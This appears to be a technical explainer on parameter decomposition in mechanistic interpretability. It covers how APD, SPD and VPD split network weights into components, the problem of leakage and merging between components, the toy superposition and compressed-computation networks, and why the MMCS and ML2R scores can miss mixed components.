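# Feature leakage between components in parameter decomposition

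## How a network is split into parameter components, and what a mixed component is

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The constants in that arithmetic are its weights, which it learns during training. There are often millions or billions of them, and reading them directly reveals very little about how the network works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the procedure the weights carry out. In one approach, parameter decomposition, researchers write the weights of a trained network, called the target model, as a sum of parts called parameter components. They hope that each component carries out one step of the computation.

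Sometimes a component also contains part of an unrelated step, which makes it a mixed component. If a researcher names it after its main function and then deletes it, behaviour unrelated to the name will also change.

### Weights, features and superposition

A network keeps most of its weights in matrices. A matrix takes in one list of numbers and gives out another, and each of its columns shows what one input number adds to the output. Here is a layer with three inputs and two hidden units:

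| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

A feature is a property of the input that the network responds to. In a language model it might be the presence of a French word, but in this layer each feature is one input number. When feature 1 is 1 and the other two are 0, the hidden units take the values (0.8, 0.6), which is the first column.

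Suppose the next layer has to restore the three inputs from the two hidden values. For each column, it can multiply the hidden values by the column's entries and add the products. With only feature 1 present, the sums are 1, 0 and −1. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is the original input. The layer also recovers features 2 and 3 exactly when either occurs alone. But if features 1 and 3 occur together, their columns cancel, both hidden values are 0, and the network loses both features.

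Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and the errors it causes are called interference. A network can tolerate interference as long as its features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero on most inputs.

A rank-one matrix reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of output. It is the outer product of a write vector u and a read vector v, which multiplies every entry of u by every entry of v. With u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (1, 0, 0), the matrix has the first column of the table and zeros elsewhere, so it responds only to feature 1. Three such matrices, one per feature, add up to the whole table.

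Two well-chosen rank-one matrices would also add up to the same matrix. Two is the smallest number that can, so the matrix has rank two. Standard tools such as singular value decomposition split a matrix into only as many components as its rank. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tools therefore cannot separate features in superposition, even in principle.

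### Why researchers split weights instead of activations

Most earlier work splits the activations, the numbers that pass between layers on a particular input. The usual technique is sparse dictionary learning, of which sparse autoencoders are the best-known form. It trains a large dictionary of directions so that a few of them can rebuild any one set of activations. The technique has taught researchers a good deal about what networks represent, but they still have to work out how the weights produce the activations. Lee Sharkey, a co-author of the parameter decomposition papers, gave this as the main difference between splitting activations and splitting parameters when he spoke to Filan in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*.

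Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that activation methods approximate a layer with simpler functions that differ in form from the layer. An explanation in terms of those functions is hard to turn into an edit of the weights or a prediction about unfamiliar data.

In the table above, both hidden units serve all three features, so describing the layer one unit at a time would mix the features together. Researchers can instead join all of a network's weights into one long vector and look for components that span units, attention heads and even layers.

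### Three successive methods

Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Each APD component is a full set of weights for the network, so the method takes a lot of compute. The user also has to set in advance how many components are used per input on average.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) replaced these large objects with subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix that researchers can later group into components. The method, SPD, learns to predict how far each subcomponent can be ablated (scaled down or removed) on a given input without changing the output. It tests these predictions with random ablations.

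In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published AdVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which adds ablations that an optimiser picks to do the most damage. They used it to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the first full language model in the series. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later paper, treats VPD as the state of the art but reports uninterpretable decompositions and poor editing on larger models.

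### What a decomposition has to satisfy

There are endlessly many ways to write a set of weights as a sum, and most of them mean nothing. Braun and colleagues set three requirements, which the later methods kept:

- **Faithfulness.** The components add up to the weights of the target model: θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, where θ is the vector of all weights and C is the number of components.
- **Minimality.** On any one input, as few components as possible suffice to reproduce the network's output.
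- **Simplicity.** Each component uses as little machinery as possible. In practice this means few layers and a low total rank.

No single requirement is enough to identify a useful split. The first two columns of the table can be treated as a small network with two features. Splitting it by rows, with one component per hidden unit, is faithful and gives two components of rank one, but every input needs both. A single component equal to the whole matrix is also faithful, and it is the only component any input needs, but it leaves the matrix undivided and fails the simplicity requirement because its rank is two. Splitting by columns does well on all three requirements, since an input with one feature needs one component, and that component has rank one.

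Braun and colleagues themselves describe a remaining loophole. A decomposition could consist of expert networks, each good at one of the target's tasks but otherwise unrelated to how the target works, plus a last component equal to the target's weights minus the sum of the experts' weights. The components would then sum exactly to the target's weights, and a single expert would be enough on any input, but the experts would reveal nothing about the target.

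To exclude such cases, the authors require that unused components can be removed partly and in any combination, not just all at once, without changing the output. The filler component fails this test because leaving any fraction of it on changes the output. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues make this condition a fourth requirement, called mechanistic faithfulness, which says that every subset of components that includes the needed ones must be enough to produce the same output.

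### Leakage, merging and spreading

The next table shows what can go wrong by dividing the two-feature network in three ways between component A, which a researcher would name after feature 1, and component B. Each pair of numbers is a column of weights to hidden units 1 and 2, in that order.

| | A, feature 1 | A, feature 2 | B, feature 1 | B, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
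| Leaking | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.15, 0.2) | (0, 0) | (−0.45, 0.6) |
| Merged | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

All three divisions add up to the same network, so checking the sum can't distinguish them, but ablation can. If the input has only feature 2, and A is removed while the layer that restores the inputs is left unchanged, the three divisions give different results. In the clean division, feature 2 still comes back as 1. In the leaking division, it comes back as 0.75, because removing A also removes a quarter of feature 2's weights. In the merged division, it comes back as 0.

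Leakage occurs when a component contains some or all of the weights that compute a second, unrelated feature. Merging is the extreme case, in which one component fully computes both. The features must be unrelated because Braun and colleagues derive their requirements from the length of the description that a decomposition gives, and two pieces that nearly always act together take less description as one component than as two. If features 1 and 2 never occurred apart, merging them would be better.

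In the leaking row, a quarter of feature 2 is in A and three quarters are in B, so any input that contains feature 2 needs both components. This is spreading, the division of one feature's computation over several components. Partial leakage of feature 2 into A is the same thing as the spreading of feature 2 over A and B, because the components must add up to the weights and any share of feature 2 in A is therefore missing from B.

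This equivalence fails in two cases. The merged division has leakage without spreading, since all of feature 2 is in one component. Spreading without leakage could occur if a third component, which held no other feature, took the quarter of feature 2 from A. A careful check therefore counts both the features in each component and the components that contain each feature.

In the leaking and merged divisions, component A has rank two because it writes in two different directions. A rank-one component can also mix features. Feature 3's column is the negative of feature 1's, so the rank-one matrix with u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (1, 0, −1) computes feature 1 when the value it reads is positive and feature 3 when that value is negative.

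Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs of this in some VPD decompositions. Certain subcomponents seemed to take part in "multiple (usually two) unrelated computations", depending on whether the incoming activations pointed strongly along the read vector or strongly against it.

Feature splitting is another fault, in which a method learns ever narrower units as the number of available units grows. Given enough units for the two-feature layer, a dictionary method could assign one to feature 1 alone, another to feature 2 alone, a third to equal mixtures, a fourth to two-to-one mixtures, and so on. Each input would then need only one unit, but the layer would still consist of two columns, with no separate mechanism for two-to-one mixtures.

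Braun and colleagues argue that parameter components avoid this because extra ones would make the sum wrong, and Bushnaq and colleagues repeat the argument in the SPD paper. The VPD paper relies mainly on ablating components in any combination. This argument seems stronger, because a filler component can always correct the sum.

"Leakage" is a descriptive name, not an established term. Braun and colleagues write that some APD components "partially represent secondary input feature computations". They describe merging as components that "fully represent two different input feature computations", and spreading as a feature's computation being divided among several components.

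In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues repeat the first of these phrases almost unchanged and add that "SPD's masks do not have this issue". A mask is the set of multipliers that turn subcomponents up or down on a given input. So, strictly, the claim is about which subcomponents count as needed, not whether they contain stray weights.

### The two test networks

Much of the evidence on leakage comes from two small networks, built so that researchers have a good idea of the right answer beforehand. In both, each input feature is supposed to have its own mechanism, the part of the weights that carries out one step of the computation. Filan objected that this tests how a network represents features more than how it computes in steps. Sharkey shared the worry, but the team had wanted simple cases in which representations and mechanisms correspond. A mixed component can be defined by counting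 features only when this correspondence holds. In a deeper network, one feature might well need several mechanisms.

The toy model of superposition, which researchers at Anthropic devised in 2022, is a larger version of the three-feature layer above. It squeezes its inputs through a narrow layer and restores them with the same matrix turned on its side:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the input, x̂ the reconstruction, W the weight matrix and b a set of learned offsets. The small version passes 5 features through 2 dimensions. Each feature is present with probability 0.05 and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. The five columns of W often settle into a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If the columns have length one, neighbours overlap by about 0.31, which the offsets have to push below zero.

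Two dimensions are easy to draw but leave a lot of interference. Braun and colleagues found APD very brittle in that case, so they added a version with 40 features and 10 dimensions. Sharkey told Filan that good settings were easier to find for the larger version, though still pretty hard. For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues also built versions with an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, between the two halves of the network.

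The second network is the toy model of compressed computation. It has 100 input features with values between −1 and 1, each present about 1% of the time, and it must output x + ReLU(x) for each feature. A fixed random matrix maps the features into a residual stream of width 1000, the channel that carries values past each layer. One layer of 50 neurons reads from this stream and adds its result back to it, and the transpose of the random matrix then maps the stream to 100 outputs.

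The stream already carries an approximate copy of x, so the neurons need to add ReLU(x), which means computing 100 such functions with 50 neurons. A network could give one neuron each to 50 features and ignore the rest. The trained network reaches a lower error than that by using several neurons for each feature and each neuron for several features. It is still imperfect. In an example from Braun and colleagues, it outputs about 1.6 for an input of 1, when the correct output is 2. Sharkey was unsure how much its solution relies on sparse inputs, and researchers still disagree about what the network computes.

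Researchers decompose only the two matrices around the neurons, W_in, which reads from the stream, and W_out, which writes to it. Almost every neuron carries weights for several features, so a component built around one feature can easily include part of another. Braun and colleagues also trained a two-layer version with 25 neurons in each layer, and Bushnaq and colleagues a three-layer version with 51 neurons and 102 features. In both, the weights for a single feature lie in more than one layer.

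## Deciding what a clean component would contain

To say that a component leaks, a researcher needs to know what it should contain. The clean, leaking and merged divisions of the two-feature layer all reproduce the network's output when no component is removed, so matching the output is not enough to identify the clean one. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar point about VPD, calling good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. For the toy networks, researchers can work out what each component should contain from the weights and the three requirements, though they have disagreed about one of the matrices.

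### One matrix per feature

In the toy model of superposition, each feature has its own column in the weight matrix W. Braun and colleagues therefore define one matrix for each feature c, which keeps that column and has zeros everywhere else:

Z⁽ᶜ⁾ = w_c e_cᵀ

Here w_c is column c of W, and e_c is a list with a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere. The matrix reads only feature c and writes w_c.

Suppose that only feature 1 is present, with the value 1, in the version whose five columns form a pentagon. W and Z⁽¹⁾ both map this input to w₁, so the hidden layer is the same with either. The second half of the full network takes the dot product of the hidden values with each column. If the columns have length one, the results are 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the other two. Offsets of −0.31 or lower make the ReLU return zero for all four absent features.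 With Z⁽¹⁾ in place of W, those four products are already zero, so the output is the same. Trained offsets do not cancel the interference perfectly, so the two outputs are only nearly equal.

These matrices meet all three requirements. They add up to W, an input needs only the matrices of the features it contains, and each matrix has rank one.

The requirements also allow almost no other answer. If one component has to handle feature 1 on its own, its first column must be w₁, so the first columns of all the other components must add up to zero. They can't do this by cancelling one another, because removing only some of them would then change the output, which the requirements don't allow. Each of those columns must therefore be zero or too small to matter, and anything larger is leakage.

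The matrices, which Braun and colleagues call "reasonable candidates" for the network's true mechanisms, are an uncertain standard because they come from the same requirements that the methods optimise. A close match shows that a method did what its designers wanted, but not that the requirements identify the steps a network actually takes. The standard is also incomplete, because each feature's offset belongs to its mechanism too. APD and SPD both keep all the offsets together in one component that is always on.

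Similar reasoning applies to W_in, the input matrix of the compressed-computation network. The network's 100 features enter the stream along random directions, which typically overlap by about 0.03. These directions are linearly independent, so each feature has a read vector that gives 1 for that feature and 0 for the other 99. Pairing each read vector with the neuron inputs its feature produces gives 100 rank-one matrices, whose sum gives the same output as W_in on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues report that APD and SPD both split W_in into one component per feature.

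### Weights that every feature uses

A network can also send every feature through the same weights. The toy model with an identity matrix I in the middle is a simple case:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

For the version with 5 features and 2 hidden dimensions, Bushnaq and colleagues expected one subcomponent for each column of W and two for I, which has rank two. SPD found these seven, and its other subcomponents shrank to almost nothing. With 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions, it found 40 for W and 10 for I. They report that APD failed on this network.

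Researchers treat the two pieces of I as one component of rank two. The network only passes two numbers on at this point, so there is no second computation to separate out, and the pieces don't have to point in any particular directions. Each piece carries part of several features, which would count as severe leakage if the pieces were separate components and leakage were measured by features per component. A feature that lay along one piece wouldn't need the other, but at most two of the five features can lie along a piece.

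This freedom accounts for some of the variation between runs. According to *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), decomposing the same network from different random starting points should not be expected to give exactly the same subcomponents, partly because some mechanisms have intrinsically high rank. Two runs can split a shared map into different subcomponents and both be correct.

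Braun and colleagues describe components as "steps in the neural network's algorithm", not representations of properties of the input. Their example is a feature that means "cat or car". A good decomposition should have separate cat and car components unless the network has a mechanism for the combined category. In that case the combined component is clean, even though a person would see two unrelated things in it. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a component leaks just by listing the inputs that activate it. They also have to know whether the network handles those inputs with separate weights.

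What a clean component would contain can also depend on the data. *Targeted Recovery* describes decompositions trained on a narrow set of inputs, where two subcomponents from distinct mechanisms in the same matrix sometimes merge into one rank-one piece. If the two mechanisms are always used together on those inputs, nothing in the training favours keeping them separate.

Weights in constant use raise a similar difficulty. In the LessWrong discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' VPD announcement, one commenter guessed that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if they were all active at every position of every text. Circuits that always act together would be hard to separate too. So when several subcomponents are active on every input, a researcher can't tell from that alone whether they form one shared mechanism or several.

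### Why a shared linear map resists splitting

APD, SPD and VPD all assume that a network's weights are a sum of components, each sufficient for its own mechanism. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, calls this weight linearity and considers it an unusual assumption. He gives a small matrix for which it fails if each feature must have its own component.

The matrix is 5I, which multiplies two numbers by 5. The network uses those two dimensions for three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

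v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The obvious component for feature 1 is 5v₁v₁ᵀ, which reads along v₁ and writes five times the result along v₁. But three such components add up to 7.5I, half as much again as the network contains. To make them add up to 5I, their strength has to fall from 5 to 10/3. When only feature 1 is present, with the value 1, they then give these outputs:

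| | Output |
|---|---|
| Component 1 | (3.33, 0) |
| Component 2 | (0.83, −1.44) |
| Component 3 | (0.83, 1.44) |
| All three, as in the network | (5, 0) |

Component 1 alone outputs 3.33 where the network outputs 5, and the other two components supply the remaining 1.67, so feature 1 is spread over all three. Removing only component 2 leaves an error of 1.44 in the second dimension, where the network's output is 0.

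Allowing components of rank two does not help. On an input with only feature 1, a researcher should be able to remove component 2 or component 3 separately without changing the output, so neither can respond to v₁. Likewise, component 1 cannot respond to v₂ or v₃. But every point in the plane is a combination of v₂ and v₃, so a linear component that outputs zero for both outputs zero for every input, and no clean split by feature exists.

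APD's requirements make 5I a single component, and Heimersheim agrees with that answer rather than treating it as a failure of the method. He credits Bushnaq with two arguments for it. If the plane held 100 million feature directions, a description with one component for each would take vastly more information than the matrix itself, which has only four entries. The split also fails if each ablation has to correspond to some change in the original weights, because no change to 5I removes just one of those directions.

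The matrix W in the toy model avoids the problem because its features arrive in separate input positions, so a component can read one and ignore the rest. Wᵀ reads overlapping directions, but the offsets and the ReLU remove the small wrong products. The matrix 5I also has overlapping inputs, but it has no threshold of its own to remove the wrong products.

### The dispute over the output matrix

W_out, the output matrix of the compressed-computation network, is a similar case because no ReLU follows it. Bushnaq and colleagues were at first unsure whether to expect one mechanism for each of the 100 features or a single mechanism for the whole matrix.

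APD split W_out into 100 components, roughly one per feature. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents, and an input with a single feature set to 0.75 seemed to activate many of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the 50 subcomponents act as one component of rank 50. They called the APD result "incorrect due to a poorly chosen value for the top-k hyperparameter", which sets how many components may be active across a batch of inputs.

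Most of the evidence cited in "Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" concerns the decomposition as a whole. SPD's components match the way the target uses its neurons more closely than APD's do, and they shrink less. "Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" also says that the result seems to fit a then-unpublished theory of computation in superposition. These are good reasons to prefer SPD, but they don't bear directly on W_out.

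SPD penalises subcomponents for being needed, and one experiment varied the strength of that penalty. When the penalty was too high, W_out split into approximately one subcomponent per feature, much as it had under APD, and the decomposition reproduced the target model's output poorly. But the high penalty also pushed the predicted importances far below 1, which could by itself explain the poor output.

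The argument about 5I gives a stronger reason to side with SPD. A clean component for feature 1 would have to add nothing when any of the other 99 features occurs alone. Those 99 features each produce a pattern of neuron activity. If the patterns together span all 50 dimensions, a linear component that adds nothing for any of them must be zero.

The shortfall can also be estimated from the number of dimensions. In the example with 5I, each of the three components supplied two thirds of its own feature's output, and these shares added up to 2, the number of dimensions. With 100 rank-one components and 50 neurons, the shares must add up to 50, so on average a component could supply only half of its feature's output by itself.

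This argument holds strictly only if the outputs must match exactly. A method that allows some error can still produce a rough split by feature. APD's training makes that easier because it runs the network with the most important components and never tests it with some of the others partly on.

A reader of the SPD paper drew a less favourable conclusion and raised it with one of the team. The reader argued that W_in was easy to split because 100 features in 1000 dimensions hardly interfere with one another. The reader thought the interesting matrix was W_out, which has to carry information about 100 features out of 50 neurons, but SPD had left it whole. Output matrices in language models also have a direct path to the output, so the reader expected to learn little about them from SPD either.

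The SPD researcher replied that leaving W_out whole is correct, because a network with a residual stream can do little better than use the matrix as one global linear map. Reading out each circuit's result separately would add a lot of noise. The researcher had assumed the opposite until Linda Linsefors pointed out the error. Bushnaq and colleagues also thank Linsefors in the SPD paper for corrections that helped them interpret this network.

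The reader was not persuaded and still expected a method to show which results W_out writes for which computation. That is reasonable to want, but a parameter decomposition can't supply separate weights for those results if the network has none.

### What the compressed-computation network computes

The same reader also objected that the network doesn't compute in superposition, so it doesn't really compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) provides the evidence for this.

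They start from the residual stream. Let W_E be the fixed random matrix that maps the features into the stream, and let f(x) be what the neurons contribute after the final mapping back to 100 outputs. The network then gives

W_EᵀW_E x + f(x)

and its training target is x + ReLU(x). If W_EᵀW_E were the identity, the neurons would only have to add ReLU(x). Because the random directions overlap slightly, it isn't, and the neurons have to make up the difference:

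f(x) = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

M is called the mixing matrix because it adds a little of every other feature to each feature's target. This mixing makes the task easier, although it looks like an extra burden.

A network that computed 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.0833 per feature. Ignoring a function gives a squared error of half the integral of ReLU(x)² from −1 to 1, or about 0.167, and the average is half that because only half of the functions are ignored. The trained network reaches about 0.06, according to the 2025 version of the work, *Compressed Computation is probably not Computation in Superposition*. Braun and colleagues had taken this lower error as a sign that the network handles more functions than it has neurons.

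Bhagat and colleagues trained a simpler network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx and reproduced the original results. When they set M to zero, the network no longer beat an error of 0.0833 on sparse inputs. As they increased random mixing from zero, the error fell until the entries of M reached a typical size of about 0.03, then rose.

One experiment tested whether mixing merely helped the network find a good solution during training. When a network trained with mixing continued training without it, the error immediately went back to the level of the 50-function solution. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that M amplifies most.

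This is strong evidence that the advantage comes from the mixing. It is less clear how the network uses the mixing, since a hand-built solution based on M alone beat 0.0833 but did not match the trained network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the case as a warning that beating a baseline doesn't show how a network did it.

For judging leakage, the finding affects the labels of the components in W_in more than their number. The 100 features still enter along independent directions, so W_in can still be split into 100 read vectors. But suppose the component for feature 7 also affects output 12. If the task were only to compute ReLU(x), that would look like a stray effect. Because the target includes mixing, it may be part of what the network learned to do for feature 7. The SPD researcher agreed with the critical reader that the network is a poorer testbed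 than the team had hoped.

### Whether components add up in other networks

Without this network, there is little evidence that weight linearity holds in the cases that matter. Heimersheim names two examples where it clearly holds, the toy model of superposition and a network that Braun and colleagues coded by hand. In both, every weight belongs to exactly one component, so the weights are easy to split. He finds these examples unsatisfying because most neurons in a realistic network probably serve several mechanisms.

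A ReLU neuron responds to the total of its inputs. Suppose a neuron receives 0.4 through one component and a stray −0.1 through another. Its output is 0.3, and ablating the second component raises it to 0.4. The first component then has a different effect than it had in the full network. Components can act independently of each other only if the weights keep such stray inputs small.

The SPD researcher was more optimistic. In the team's theory of circuits in superposition, the weights of the separate circuits add up to the weights of the network, and the researcher had not managed to devise a general theory in which they don't. Many variables can share a few dimensions of activity, but a network can't contain more circuits than it has weights. Heimersheim also found the theory encouraging, but he knew of no trained network that behaved that way and remained unsure.

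He also pointed out that a weaker condition might hold where weight linearity fails. Take a network with mechanisms A, B and C. For every ablation there could be some set of weights that carries out just the mechanisms that remain, such as θ_AB when C is gone. Weight linearity demands in addition that these weights add up, so that

θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C

If a network met only the weaker condition, its mechanisms would be distinct but no sum of components would be clean, and better training could not remove that kind of mixing.

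Researchers now have a more suitable network to test this on. A commenter on the 2025 version of the mixing study suggested a training loss that weights large errors more heavily. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* by averaging the fourth power of the error instead of the square. They also removed the residual connection, which eliminated the mixing.

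With squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 functions and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all of them about equally well. The solution that ignores half had a loss about 28 times as high. Each feature switches on its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. As a check that these sets identify the features, the activity produced by one feature was moved onto the neurons of another. In every pair tested, the second feature's output was then the strongest.

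Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network as a test case with a known answer for APD and SPD. Its input matrix should split into 100 columns, one for each set of neurons. Its output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, a linear map that undoes the input step as well as possible. The output matrix should stay whole, by the argument about 5I.

The word "leaks" is also used for the effect an active feature has, through shared neurons, on the outputs of inactive ones. This is interference within the target network, not leakage between components, and a faithful decomposition has to preserve it.

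## Scoring components against known weights

In the toy model of superposition, the correct decomposition is a list of matrices that each hold one column of W, so researchers can measure how close a trained decomposition is to it. Braun and colleagues did this for APD with one score for direction and one for size, and Bushnaq and colleagues later used the same two scores for SPD. Both scores can be perfect even when a component mixes features.

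### Direction and size

The direction score is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a network with m features,

MMCS = (1/m) Σⱼ max_c cos(p_c,ⱼ , wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is column j of W, and p_c,ⱼ is column j of component c. For each feature, the researcher compares the target's column with the same column of every component and keeps the highest cosine similarity. The score is the average of these values over all features.

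The size score is the mean L2 ratio (ML2R), which takes its name from the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector:

ML2R = (1/m) Σⱼ ‖p_b(j),ⱼ‖ / ‖wⱼ‖

Here b(j) is the component with the highest cosine for column j. A score of 1 means that the best-matching columns are, on average, as long as the target's columns.

In SPD, column j of a subcomponent is the write vector u multiplied by entry j of the read vector v. All the columns therefore lie along u, so the cosine for a feature doesn't depend on how strongly the subcomponent reads it. A subcomponent that barely reads feature 2 could still get a cosine of 1 for it, but ML2R would be low because the matching column would have almost no length.

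These are the published scores, with standard deviations:

| | MMCS | ML2R |
|---|---|---|
| APD, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 ± 0.000 | 0.893 ± 0.004 |
| APD, 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 ± 0.003 | 0.935 ± 0.001 |
| SPD, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.993 ± 0.002 |
| SPD, 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.010 ± 0.007 |
| SPD, 5 features, with identity matrix | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.992 ± 0.010 |
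| SPD, 40 features, with identity matrix | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.031 ± 0.001 |

The last two rows score only W, not the identity matrix. To get APD's 5-feature result, Braun and colleagues had to estimate each component's importance from the decomposed network instead of the target model. This change did not help in their other experiments.

A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 3.6 degrees, but a high MMCS is easy to get in two dimensions. SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the 5-feature model, and the best of 20 random directions in a plane would have an average cosine of about 0.98 with any given column. In 10 dimensions, where APD started with 50 components, the best of 50 random directions would average only about 0.66, so APD's 0.996 there is much stronger evidence than its 0.998 in the plane.

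Random baselines matter for other methods too. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use MMCS to compare decompositions from different random seeds and give baselines, including about 0.13 for untrained write vectors.

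### Where the missing size goes

APD's columns point in the right direction but are too short, by about 11% in the 5-feature model and 6.5% in the 40-feature model. Braun and colleagues call this shrinkage and compare it to the known tendency of sparse autoencoders to underestimate how strongly a feature is present.

In an autoencoder, the missing strength can become reconstruction error. Braun and colleagues observed that APD's components did add up to W, so if the best-matching component has only 89% of a column, the rest must be spread across the other components. The same is true of shrinkage in any faithful parameter decomposition.

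The missing weight is also leakage if the components that hold it have features of their own. Braun and colleagues conjecture that they do. In their account, the target model's output contains noise from interference between features, and APD trains its active components to reproduce this noise, so each learns small amounts of other mechanisms. The two scores can't confirm this, because APD had 10 more components than it needed in the 40-feature model, and the same ML2R could result if those spare components held all the missing weight.

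Another possible cause is a shortage of components during training, which would favour putting parts of several features into one component. In the 5-feature model, APD could use 432 components per batch of 2,048 inputs, but such a batch contains about 512 features on average. These figures are not conclusive either, because the offsets cancel features with very small values, and those features may not need a component.

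Braun and colleagues also blame a more general conflict between two parts of APD's training. APD keeps components simple by penalising their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions. This penalty favours small weights as well as low rank. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if a component in the right direction shrinks, others have to compensate to keep the sum correct. SPD has no such penalty because its subcomponents have rank one from the start. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute SPD's lack of shrinkage to the fact that it penalises how much each subcomponent is needed, not how large its weights are.

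An ML2R above 1 deserves the same scrutiny as one below 1. In the 40-feature model with an identity matrix, SPD's best-matching columns are about 3% too long. If the subcomponents add up exactly to W, the other subcomponents must contain a small negative amount of those columns. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average, so one column that is 20% too long and another that is 20% too short would together give an ML2R of 1.

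### A merged component with perfect scores

The two-feature layer from the first section shows what the scores can detect. Its columns, w₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and w₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), both have length one. In one decomposition, component 1 holds all of w₁ and 0.3 of w₂, and component 2 holds the remaining 0.7 of w₂. In another, component 1 holds both columns in full and component 2 is empty.

| | Leaking | Merged |
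|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | w₁ and 0.3 w₂ | w₁ and w₂ |
| Component 2 | 0.7 w₂ | nothing |
| MMCS | 1 | 1 |
| ML2R | 0.85 | 1 |
| Share of component 1 outside its main column | 8.3% | 50% |

In the leaking division, component 1 matches column 1 perfectly. For column 2, both components point in exactly the right direction, so the cosine is again 1 and either could count as the match. If component 2 counts, the size ratios for the two columns are 1 and 0.7, and their average, ML2R, is 0.85. If component 1 counts instead, the ratio for column 2 is 0.3 and ML2R falls to 0.65. In a real decomposition, tiny differences in direction could decide which component counts.

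The merged division has perfect scores because component 1 is the best match for both columns, and neither formula prevents a component from being counted twice. A researcher who relied on MMCS and ML2R would prefer it to the leaking division. With any number of features, a single unrestricted component equal to W scores 1 on both metrics. For the 5-feature model, Braun and colleagues also drew APD's components. Each corresponds to one column, so the drawing rules out merging, which the scores alone could not do.

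The last row of the table is an illustration, not a published metric. It divides the squared length of everything outside a component's main column by the squared length of the whole component. For component 1, this gives 0.09/1.09 (8.3%) in the leaking division and 1/2 (50%) in the merged one.

Squaring makes the share understate small leaks. In the leaking division the share is 8.3%, but removing component 1 would take away 30% of feature 2's weights. The share would also be misleading for the pieces of a shared identity matrix, as would a count of features per component. Still, it depends on all the columns of a component, while MMCS and ML2R use only those that are the best match for something.

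A stricter matching rule would solve part of the problem. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, pairs learned directions with true features one to one, choosing the pairs with the highest total similarity. Under this rule, component 1 of the merged division could count for only one column. Column 2 would get the empty component, and the average would fall to 0.5. But the leaking division would still score 1, because each column would have its own component pointing in exactly the right direction.

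*SynthSAEBench* also measures feature uniqueness, which is the number of different features that are best matches, divided by the number of learned directions. The score is lower when several directions track the same feature. It wouldn't reveal a leak, because it too uses only each direction's best match.

### Why the scores are more informative for SPD

The merged division needs a component of rank two. SPD's subcomponents have rank one, so none of them can perfectly match two columns that point along different lines. A single subcomponent can still serve two unrelated features if their columns lie on the same line, like those of features 1 and 3 in the first section.

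SPD's score roughly limits how much leakage there can be in the 5-feature model, whose features form a pentagon. Suppose subcomponent 1 writes w₁ and also reads feature 2 with strength 0.2. It then writes 0.2w₁ on feature 2, which is in the wrong direction. To keep the sum correct, subcomponent 2 has to write w₂ − 0.2w₁, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.98 with w₂. If the leakage were equal across columns, an MMCS that rounds to 1.000 would allow a stray read strength of about 0.03.

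SPD's near-perfect scores are good evidence of clean subcomponents in this model, while similar scores for APD would be weaker evidence. The estimate assumes that no third subcomponent cancels the stray weights. If one did, subcomponent 2 could match w₂ perfectly while the other two held equal and opposite amounts of stray weight. Finding those stray weights would require an ablation test.

### Comparing how components use neurons

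Because features share neurons in the compressed-computation network, Braun and colleagues compared the target with its components by measuring how much each neuron contributes to each feature. For feature 7, the calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply feature 7's direction in the residual stream by W_in. This gives 50 numbers, one for how strongly each neuron reads the feature.
2. Multiply the row of the final matrix that produces output 7 by W_out. This gives another 50 numbers, one for how strongly each neuron affects that output.
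3. Multiply the two lists entry by entry.

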